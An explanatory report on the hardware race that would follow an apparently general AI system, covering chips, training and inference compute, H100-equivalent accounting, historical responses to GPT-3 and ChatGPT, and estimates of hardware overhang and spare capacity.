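# Scaling Compute After a System Shows General Intelligence, and the Hardware Race That Follows

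## The scenario and the basic concepts

Forecasters and policy analysts who study artificial intelligence often consider the point at which an AI system can do most kinds of intellectual work, such as writing software, running a research project, or drafting a contract. Such a system would run on chips that somebody has to own or rent. Its developer would want many more chips to run the system widely and to train a better one, and rival companies and governments would want chips of their own. How large would that race for hardware be, how fast would it come, and could anyone steer it?

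The usual name for such a system is artificial general intelligence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. That definition is too strict for forecasting a hardware race, because a board that approves a huge chip order acts on what it believes about a system. A more useful concept is an apparently general system, meaning an AI system that decision-makers believe can do most kinds of intellectual work, whether or not they are right.

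A forecaster can start by asking whether the people who control the budgets would see enough in the system to order a scale-up. If so, the next step is to estimate how much hardware already exists, since a stock far larger than the system needs (a hardware overhang) would let the scale-up begin at once. How much of that stock one developer can get, and how soon, depends on contracts, money and electricity. The forecaster then has to estimate what the developer would gain from the added hardware, and after that how rivals would respond, how quickly they would acquire the capability themselves, and whether the leader would extend its lead. The last step is to estimate what changes if governments control who obtains the chips or what the owners do with them.

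### Chips and clusters

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, which is an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions that can run side by side. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Unlike the ordinary processor in a computer, a GPU performs many calculations at the same time, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, does a narrower range of work than a GPU and can do it faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware and models, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that one AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

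A cluster is a set of chips with fast connections between them. *Compute at Scale* (2023) distinguishes a cluster from a data center, which also includes the supporting infrastructure and may hold several clusters. The industry has no standard definitions of these terms, so a headline about a "data center" or a "supercomputer" may refer to one cluster or to several at the same site. A forecaster needs to know which is meant to estimate what the chips can do together.

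Inside the building, the chips sit in cabinets called racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall, and its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a typical rack in a data center that doesn't run AI. Engineers accept the heat and the liquid cooling it requires because chips placed close together can exchange data quickly.

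### Why training needs linked chips and inference does not

Training is the computation that produces a model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training examples well. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, using its now-fixed parameters to turn a user's request into an answer.

Training takes so many chips partly because it requires so many operations. Epoch AI calculated that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to perform the operations used to train xAI's model Grok 4, and the iPad has too little memory to hold the model. To finish within weeks or months, developers spread the work over thousands of chips.

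The chips need fast links because their shares of the work depend on one another. In data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different examples. Each group uses its examples to calculate how the parameters should change, and this set of changes is called the gradient. The groups must then synchronize their gradients to keep the copies identical, as *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes. The next step can't begin until they finish, so one slow connection can hold up the whole cluster.

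The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), trained its model Beam. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, took 21.9 days on 6,144 linked Nvidia chips. The published figures imply roughly 470,000 steps, or one about every four seconds. Each chip could exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with others in its rack, but its connection to other racks ran at 400 gigabits per second, well over ten times slower. Reflection therefore kept the pieces of each layer of the model within a rack.

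Inference has no such common step. One user's request does not depend on another's, so separate copies of a model can run in separate buildings. The smallest number of chips that can run a copy depends mainly on memory. Beam's 501 billion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, and each of the chips that Reflection used for serving holds about 288 gigabytes. Eight of these chips can run Beam with inputs of up to a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Four are enough if the operator stores the parameters in a more compact number format. The number of copies that a cluster can run follows from figures like these.

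Smaller models need less hardware. *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring with an Open-Weight Model* (2026) describes running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a current open-weight model, on a single machine with four A100 chips, a design from 2020.

Training and inference overlap more than their definitions suggest. After pretraining, Reflection improved Beam by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This stage used about 10,500 chips for four weeks. For every chip that updated parameters, between 3.9 and 5.4 others ran the model to produce attempts. Roughly four fifths of the chips in this training run were therefore doing inference, which makes the two harder to tell apart from outside a data center.

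### Counting compute

Compute is the computing power used for AI. People measure it either as a stock of chips or as the number of operations those chips have performed, much as they measure a power station by its capacity or by the electricity it generates in a year.

For the stock, the difficulty is that chips differ. The common remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses any AI chip as a number of Nvidia H100 chips of the same on-paper speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the peak number of 8-bit operations per second, a low-precision kind of arithmetic now common in AI work. For the H100 that figure is 1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The conversion is:

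$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{1{,}979 \text{ trillion}}$$

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100e.

A count in H100e is only as accurate as the chips' specification sheets. It also ignores memory and communication between chips, both of which affect inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e can therefore badly understate how much newer chips add to inference capacity.

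The number of operations a stock of chips performs is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the seconds they run, and the fraction of peak speed they achieve. Reflection AI trained Beam on 6,144 chips, each with a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second at the precision used. At peak speed, they could have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations over the 21.9-day run. By a standard approximation, training requires six operations per active parameter per token. Beam activates only 23.4 billion of its parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The useful work was therefore around an eighth of the theoretical maximum. Even in steady running the chips reached only 21% of peak speed, and failures and restarts took up nearly a quarter of the run's time.

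### Three ways to raise capability

Once a system exists, its developer can make it more capable by adding chips, improving the software, or running the model longer on each task. More chips allow a larger training run or more copies working on a problem.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute is needed to reach a given capability, and it rises as software methods improve. Multiplying it by physical compute gives effective compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) frames the idea in terms of how much more training compute a developer would have needed to match a given performance if the methods had not improved. If an old method needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations to reach some score and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁴, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. If the developer also doubles the physical compute in its next training run, effective compute rises sixfold.

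Developers measure such gains on small models before they commit a large cluster. Reflection AI trained a series of models of increasing size with its existing recipe and fitted a curve to the results:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of prediction error; *C* is the number of training operations; *a* is a positive constant; *b* is negative, so that error falls as compute grows; and *c* is a floor that the curve approaches. To test a change, Reflection trains a model with it, notes the loss, and solves the curve for the compute that the old recipe would have needed to get there. Dividing this by the compute actually used gives the gain:

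$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

A result of 1.5 means that the old recipe would have needed 50% more compute. Reflection ignores changes under 5%, because chance differences between training runs can produce them.

Effective compute combines several things into one number, which leaves out details a forecaster should know. Efficiency gains depend on the chosen measure of performance, so a method can triple efficiency on one test and improve it much less on another. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists further problems. Some calculations must be done in sequence, and extra chips cannot speed them up. An improvement may work better at one scale than at another. New methods may also reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible. In a race, this would help the followers, who can reproduce existing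 capabilities, more than the leader, who needs new ones. *GATE* still keeps the concept as a useful abstraction.

The remaining route is to run the model for longer, which Bengio and colleagues call inference-time scaling. The model uses more computing power to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. The gains have been particularly large in mathematics, software engineering and science. The parameters can stay unchanged, so a developer could apply this to a new system on the first day. However, every task requires the extra computation, and chips working on one hard problem for an hour are unavailable for training or other users during that time.

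### Three clocks

The system's appearance can be dated in three ways. The capability clock starts when the system can do the work, the developer's clock starts when the developer recognizes that it can, and the rivals' clock starts when competitors and governments recognize it.

A system can have a new capability for some time before anyone notices. Bengio and colleagues write that even developers often struggle to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a company that doesn't test a system thoroughly before deploying it internally may discover what it can do only while staff are already using it.

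The gap between the developer's clock and the rivals' clock depends on what the developer keeps to itself. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* That is at best a rough guide to the gap, since pretraining is only one stage of development and rivals may hear things before a release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives more recent cases, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appear to have been used inside their companies before public release. It adds that a system may never be released at all. Governments may not be better informed than competitors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do.

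Two of these clocks track belief, so they can start even if the capability clock has not. A rival that mistakes an impressive demonstration for general intelligence may order chips, and those chips will add as much compute as if it had been right.

The clocks also help distinguish capability lag from reaction time. Capability lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and another actor reaching it. If a system has the capability in month 0, its developer realizes this in month 2, rivals find out in month 6, and one of them matches it in month 12, the lag is twelve months, although the rival needed only six once it knew. Between months 2 and 6, the developer could gather chips without rivals knowing why.

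Published estimates of lag usually compare publicly available models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. If the leader had used its model privately for three months before release, and the follower had released its model immediately, the actual capability lag would be seven months.

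### The actors

Some companies appear under more than one of these headings; Google appears under three.

- Frontier developers train the most capable models; Epoch AI counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the largest.
- Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle rent out computing power, and cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.
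- Chip makers include designers such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips.
- States can restrict exports of chips and chip-making machines, regulate developers, and acquire compute for their own purposes.
- Groups with little hardware, from university laboratories to criminal gangs, can run open-weight models on a few chips or rent more, but they cannot train a frontier model from scratch.

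## Deciding whether a system will set off a scale-up

Since chip orders depend on what buyers believe, a forecaster needs to know who controls the budgets and what would persuade them that more hardware will be worth the money. In 2020 the people to convince were executives at a few rich technology companies. Investors and lenders matter more now that AI spending exceeds the cash most of those companies generate. Governments can fund a project themselves or delay one by restricting data centers.

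A rough test for a single buyer compares the cost of a project with what is at stake. Let *C* be the cost and *p* the buyer's probability that the larger system will work as hoped. Let *G* be the profit it would then bring, and *L* the existing business that the buyer would lose to rivals by staying out. Ordering the hardware makes sense if

$$p > \frac{C}{G + L}$$

For a $1 billion project with a possible gain of $1 trillion and no other losses if it fails, the threshold probability of success is 0.1%. If competition would leave the buyer only 1% of that gain, the threshold rises to 10%. The formula depends on companies acting on a small chance of success when the possible gain is large enough, and the history of GPT-3 suggests that they often don't.

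### GPT-3 and the missing response

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It had 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Two months later, Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, called it "the trigger for 100x larger projects at Google, Facebook and the like", and expected them within months.

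Jones compared the cost of a larger model with what big technology companies were already spending. The compute to train GPT-3 had cost about $5 million, and the labor perhaps another $10 million. A model 100 times larger might cost $1 billion or so, about 1% of the roughly $100 billion that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent each year on research and capital equipment. Investors were already putting $2 billion at a time into Waymo, a self-driving car company whose product was much further from market.

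Jones also listed possible obstacles. Published scaling curves suggested that the gains could break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the computation required grew quickly with input length. A model 1,000 times larger would need 10 trillion tokens of training data, and linking 500,000 chips would be far harder than linking 500. Competition might wipe out the profits. Running the larger model might cost $2 a page, though Jones doubted that this would deter anyone.

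Chip supply looked like a harder limit. GPT-3's chips were worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data center sales, so a project 100 times larger would have taken a full quarter's output. Several of these limits have since eased. Reflection AI trained Beam on more than twice the data that Jones thought a giant model would need. Nvidia now sells $107.6 billion of data center products in a quarter, so $1 billion is less than one day's sales.

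In a comment under the post and an essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen agreed that the hardware and money existed but argued that rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions". GPT-3 had used only about twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that Google's DeepMind had published in 2017. In Branwen's view, Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, wanted research it could soon put into products, while DeepMind expected to build general intelligence piece by piece, in imitation of the brain. OpenAI had less money than either and had bet that simple methods would keep improving with size. Branwen thought a rival would have to admit that its own approach was wrong before it could copy OpenAI's.

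Jones and another participant disagreed mainly about how executives respond to a competitor's success. Jones thought it natural for an executive to ask why a competitor had something so valuable that their own company lacked. The other participant pointed to car makers, who could have decided at any time in the previous 15 years that the future was electric but were slow to switch.

The early evidence favored Branwen. Five months after GPT-3 appeared, no newer model had more than 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's count. Nine months after the post, Jones called it "shrill" and said the mistake was treating an extreme personal reaction to GPT-3 as typical. Jones knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of GPT-3. A chip shortage may explain part of the delay, but it can't explain all of it, because nobody had announced even a project ten times GPT-3's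 size, which would have needed only a tenth of Nvidia's sales for one quarter.

Imitation came more slowly. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted two models from 2020, 21 from 2022 and 42 from 2023 that were trained with more than 10²³ operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took. In May 2022, Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that several organizations had built their own GPT-3s and that DeepMind and Google Brain were making scale a priority. So belief in scaling was spreading before the public had heard of any of this.

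### ChatGPT, and a score for the forecast

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Branwen describes it as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page. Three weeks later, Google was massively expanding its efforts to catch up, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, citing the New York Times, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had "upended" the work of several groups. Pichai later merged Google Brain with DeepMind and had the combined lab work on Gemini, a decision Branwen also traces to ChatGPT.

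The technology barely changed between November and December, so this is unusually clear evidence that belief starts a race. ChatGPT raised *p* in the formula because millions of people could try it themselves. It also raised *L* because Google could see a threat to its search business.

In May 2022, Branwen's essay predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. A later note calls this the essay's most important wrong prediction, and adds that no one can foresee when ordinary people will be convinced, partly because they don't know what will convince them.

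Epoch AI's estimates of training compute make it possible to score Jones's forecast. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

| Model | Training operations | Multiple of GPT-3 | Months after Jones's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 159 | 41 |
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,465 | 55 |

The figures for GPT-4 and Gemini are imprecise, so the date of the first 100-fold model could be off by some months. Even so, Jones was right about the size and wrong about the timing, since Jones later said that "months" could mean 18 at most. Gemini came after 41 months, 28 of them before ChatGPT and 13 after it. Jones's timescale was about right if counted from ChatGPT, the event that convinced Google's management.

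Google already had large chip orders on the way in 2022, so a rival without them would need longer than 13 months. OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 before ChatGPT existed, so the leader had scaled up without any such shock. When forecasting, it helps to estimate separately how long persuasion will take and how long building will take. Persuasion took longer in this case, and it is also harder to predict.

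### What people came to believe in 2026

Far more people now believe that scale works, and the demonstrations have become harder to dismiss. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The communities around Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the result. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had projected a date around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

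The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was one of a series of results that month. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but added that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult kind of mental work.

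Hardware spending depends on whether people with budgets agree. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote after the proof that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. He said the remaining obstacles were specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Experiments run on chips, so an executive who believes this has a reason to order more. But there is no sign yet that Meta has ordered more in response. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company had already raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has also called for most computing power to go to serving customers rather than to AI that improves itself.

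A chief executive who is convinced by a demonstration may still have to persuade lenders to fund a scale-up. The Nasdaq, the technology-heavy American stock index, fell 10% in the week before Wang's post became news. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, attributes much of the fall to financing. Interest rates were high, and AI spending had pushed free cash flow below zero at most of the large American cloud companies, which increasingly borrow to cover the shortfall.

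Voters can also obstruct a scale-up. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on November 5 after Democratic gains in the US elections, because investors feared tougher scrutiny of AI and data center delays, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Wang's post then drew angry replies from both left and right. Political belief in powerful AI may therefore slow a scale-up as easily as fund it.

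### Why expert forecasts look so much later

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel surveyed in April and May gave dates decades away for artificial general intelligence. The survey question defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The system could cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labor.

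The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, said 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their chance for each date gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

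Part of the gap between this panel and Wang comes from different definitions. A system that could automate AI research but couldn't run a law practice would fail the panel's test but could still justify an enormous chip order. The same is true of a system that its developer refused to sell. The question is also about when more than half of a panel will agree, whereas a single company's board can start a scale-up.

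The rest is a disagreement about how far success in one field carries over to others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything that can be tested, including improving AI. But Alpöge had the opening idea and steered Claude toward the right setting for it, and much professional work has no equivalent of a proof checker.

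The panel answered before the autumn's proofs, and an AI model nearly reached one of the panel's year-end forecasts before the survey closed. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task an AI agent can complete with 80% success, based on how long the task would take a human expert. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On May 8 that year, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours, up from a previous best of 1.5 hours. The panel's 2050 date is best read as a forecast for a very demanding milestone, and some buyers are likely to act long before then.

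### Signs of a response, and false alarms

Four developments would suggest that a response has begun:

- Companies that had stayed out start training models near the leader's size. Branwen proposed this indicator in 2020, and the count of large models shows it turning positive by 2022.
- Managers pull people off other projects, as Google's did in December 2022.
- A company raises its spending plan after the demonstration, and by more than it was already doing. Meta raised the bottom of its range at every quarterly report after January 2026, so another small increase would mean little.
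- Lenders finance new chips without demanding much higher interest. Croucher suggests watching this alongside spending plans and free cash flow.

Other events attract more attention and are weaker evidence:

- A record parameter count. Within nine months of Jones's post Google had published a model with many times GPT-3's parameters, but nobody had announced a training run with anything close to 100 times its compute. Models such as Beam use only a small part of their parameters for each token.
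- An alarmed post or memo. OpenAI declared its own "code red" in December 2025, as Google's Gemini gained ground. The memo promised a new model within a week and acknowledged that ChatGPT needed major improvements, Fortune (2025) reported, which is product work and doesn't imply a hardware order.
- A jump in a prediction market. After the Riemann proof, the odds that somebody would settle P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, before 2028 went from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thought the old price too low and the jump an overreaction.
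- A swing in share prices. Nvidia lost 23% in a week in November 2026, partly because its chief executive had resigned over a personal scandal. The board reinstated him the following Monday.

### When the developer keeps the system secret

Rivals can respond only to what they know about. One reader of Jones's post pointed out that a laboratory close to general intelligence would have good commercial and safety reasons to say nothing. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who held that the one atomic secret worth keeping was that a bomb was possible. Wiener thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it. If so, a developer that shows its results but hides its methods still gives away much of what rivals need to know. The Riemann proof is at least consistent with this, since Alpöge's timeline begins with a mathematical result that OpenAI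 announced on October 6 and ends with the finished proof at Anthropic 41 days later.

Scaling up in secret is hard, though, because most developers need other people's chips and money. Jones wondered whether OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside users partly as a demonstration for investors. A developer with a more powerful system might show it privately to one lender and one cloud company. Everyone else would then see the purchases before learning the reason for them.

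Google's 13 months give a rough idea of how much time a developer might gain by staying quiet. Suppose a developer demonstrates its system publicly in month 0 and a well-equipped rival is convinced by month 1. The rival has its own larger model 13 months later, in month 14. If the developer stays quiet for six months, the rival finishes in month 20. If an unexplained chip order reveals the system in month 3, the rival finishes in month 16, and the developer has gained only two months.

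Public data won't settle whether such a system exists. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories may train large models without announcing them, and don't know how many have. Silence can be a clue. By 1940 some scientists had stopped talking about an atomic bomb, and people had begun to wonder why. *Scientific American* told readers that year not to worry, but the British bomb project was already under way. Companies also stop publishing for ordinary commercial reasons, so silence is stronger evidence when a company is also buying hardware that its known products don't need.

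## Estimating the spare hardware at the moment of discovery

A developer that already controls enough chips can scale up a new system without placing an order that anyone would notice. Whether it has enough depends on how much hardware the system needs when it first works. Let *H* be the hardware that the developer can put to work at once, and *h* the hardware that one copy needs to run at a useful speed. The number of copies it can run straight away is

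$$N = \frac{H}{h}$$

In a hardware overhang, *N* is very large when somebody finds the software. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the usual definition, a situation in which the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time developers have written the software for one. If the owners switch that hardware to AI, the world goes from having no such systems to having many almost at once. In the opposite case, developers finish the software while the hardware is still expensive, and the first systems stay rare.

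### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with a forecast that several AI researchers had made in different versions. They expected exponential improvement in hardware to make processing power beyond that of the human brain cheap within a few decades. The software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades, so such AI would probably exist before 2060.

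Critics usually attacked the step from hardware to software, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program a mind. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the work, gives this objection a good deal of support. Hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. The bottleneck might therefore be rare insights, and experiments that researchers have to do one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for a year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten years.

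Suppose first that hardware is the last thing researchers need. They already have the right methods, so they build the system as soon as the largest computer they can afford can run it. The system takes up that whole computer, and *N* is about 1. Running more copies requires more chips, so growth starts at the pace of chip progress.

Now suppose that software is last. Chips keep improving while researchers look for the missing idea. If affordable hardware doubles every *d* years, and the idea comes *t* years after the hardware was good enough, then

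$$N = 2^{t/d}$$

If computing power doubles every two years and the software arrives 20 years after hardware could first run it, there would be room for 1,024 copies on the first day. The owner could also run fewer copies faster, or a bigger version. Salamon (2011) emphasized that if only software is holding AI back, the first system might think far faster than a human. But some calculations have to run in sequence, so extra copies are the safer assumption.

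Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an optimist about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while a pessimist should expect a late and sudden one. They found it hard to make a coherent case for a transition that is both late and smooth. Sandberg considered a sudden transition more dangerous because it would give developers little time to make the systems safe and a strong reason to cut corners. One possible remedy was to speed up brain emulation (copying a brain's workings into software) so that it arrived while hardware was still scarce. But Sandberg accepted that neuroscience might be the bottleneck, in which case the overhang would return.

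### Can a transition be late and smooth?

The formula assumes that chips keep improving during the delay. If chip progress stalled for 20 years, a late discovery would find little spare hardware. (Some people argue that limits on AI development would have the opposite effect, by letting unused chips pile up.)

It also assumes that the software is either missing or complete. In practice a developer can often make up for weaker methods with more compute, so whoever reaches a capability first is likely to have used about as much compute as they could afford, whatever the year. A discovery in 2045 could still strain that year's largest cluster, and a better version would have to wait for new chips. The transition could therefore be both late and fairly smooth.

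Partial success before the breakthrough would make the transition even more gradual. Language models earned money long before many people thought them general, and companies built data centers to run them. A new system would replace a somewhat weaker one on chips already in use, so total output would rise by the difference between the two. The jump would be much larger in Shulman and Sandberg's software-last case, because the hardware would have done no comparable work before the breakthrough.

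Their claim that an early transition would be gradual has a different problem, which is that training a model generally takes far more hardware than running a copy. Hardware can therefore be the last ingredient needed for training and still be plentiful for running the result. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog noted that one training run could thus produce a capability nobody had before, and anyone with the model's parameters could then run many copies. The pseudonymous devrandom (2024) estimated in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that the training hardware could run around a million or more copies at once.

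The theoretical model in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) helps to check the figure of a million copies. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, can work on about 870 requests at once. Beyond that, adding requests doesn't raise the rack's total output. If each request counts as one copy at work, a million copies need about 83,000 chips. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the limit falls to 130 requests per rack, and a million copies need about 550,000 chips, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s, or most of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A million copies is therefore plausible for light work on a very large training cluster, but probably too high for long tasks.

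After the first day, AI systems could become more capable even without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers systems that do this by finding better training methods and model designs.

Shulman and Sandberg were right that spare hardware determines how large the first jump can be. The date of the discovery doesn't predict the amount of spare hardware well, so forecasters do better to estimate *H* and *h* directly.

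### Four reserves called "overhang"

Estimating *H* is harder than it sounds because people use "overhang" to mean several different things. *Taboo compute overhang* reports that its author's friends, when asked what the term meant, most often said that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. It rejects this definition as useless, since very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. It prefers to define overhang as developers' ability to quickly scale up the largest training runs. One commenter instead used the term for how much more intelligence AI-assisted research could get out of the compute that trained the first general system.

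For a count of available hardware, it is best to separate idle chips, chips busy with other work, unused factory capacity and unspent money.

Idle chips are the easiest spare hardware to use, but they are also the hardest to find. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. Many of the others were presumably waiting to be installed. Installation took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in the spring of 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year, so this reserve mostly reflects a delay in the supply chain.

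Chips busy with other work make up a much larger reserve. The five largest frontier developers probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, and models for fields such as biology and robotics. A developer that wants these chips must persuade their owners to give up that work. Even a rival may agree if the price is high enough. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, along with part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year.

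Factories take longer to respond, and their spare capacity is uneven. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's production of advanced logic dies, the silicon that does the calculating. But they used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and over 90% of the advanced packaging that joins it to the dies. The supply of logic dies would have allowed output to rise about eightfold, but with packaging and memory fixed, it could have risen by at most 11%. A report of spare capacity at a chip factory is therefore a poor guide to how much output could rise, unless it concerns the scarcest part.

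Unspent money takes the longest to turn into working chips. Jones's 2020 forecast relied mainly on this reserve, and some of it remains. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* reports that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have paid for three years of TSMC's capital spending. But spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and the large cloud companies already borrow to pay for part of it.

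On the first day, *H* includes the developer's idle chips and any busy chips the developer can reassign without outside approval. The other reserves affect how fast *H* grows afterwards.

### From overhang to shortage

Steve Newman's essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), in the newsletter Second Thoughts, uses "overhang" in a wider sense. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. There was also plenty of digital text to train on, and most office work had moved to computers. Newman argues that this unused potential drove the AI boom and may run out over the next few years.

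By May 2026, Newman saw demand for compute exceeding supply. AI companies were tightening usage limits, and the rental price of four-year-old H100 chips had begun to rise sharply after a long decline. Epoch AI estimated that hourly GPU prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Owners had a strong incentive to rent out idle chips at those prices, so it is unlikely that many useful chips were idle.

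Newman also writes that the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, and Newman's caption for the accompanying graph gives the period as 3.5 years. That number is far too high. Epoch AI estimates that capacity has grown by 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Over 3.5 years the central estimate gives

$$3.3^{3.5} \approx 65$$

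The top of the interval gives about a 140-fold increase. Continuing the central trend to May 2026, when the essay appeared, gives about 185-fold. To increase 1,000-fold in 3.5 years, capacity would have to grow 7.2-fold each year. Elsewhere in the essay, Newman says capacity doubles every seven months, which is six doublings in 3.5 years, or a 64-fold increase.

Epoch AI's sales figures are consistent with this. The chip makers in its database sold about 71,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2022 and 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, a rise of about 55-fold. The larger number may come from a chart of cumulative sales. Epoch counts only chips sold since 2022, so its running total starts near zero and leaves out chips that data centers already owned. That total grew from about 47,000 H100e after the first, incomplete quarter to 20 million by the end of 2025, a rise of more than 400-fold,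 mostly because of where the count begins.

More recent growth has been slower. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold, so only 2023 came close to the pace Newman's number implies.

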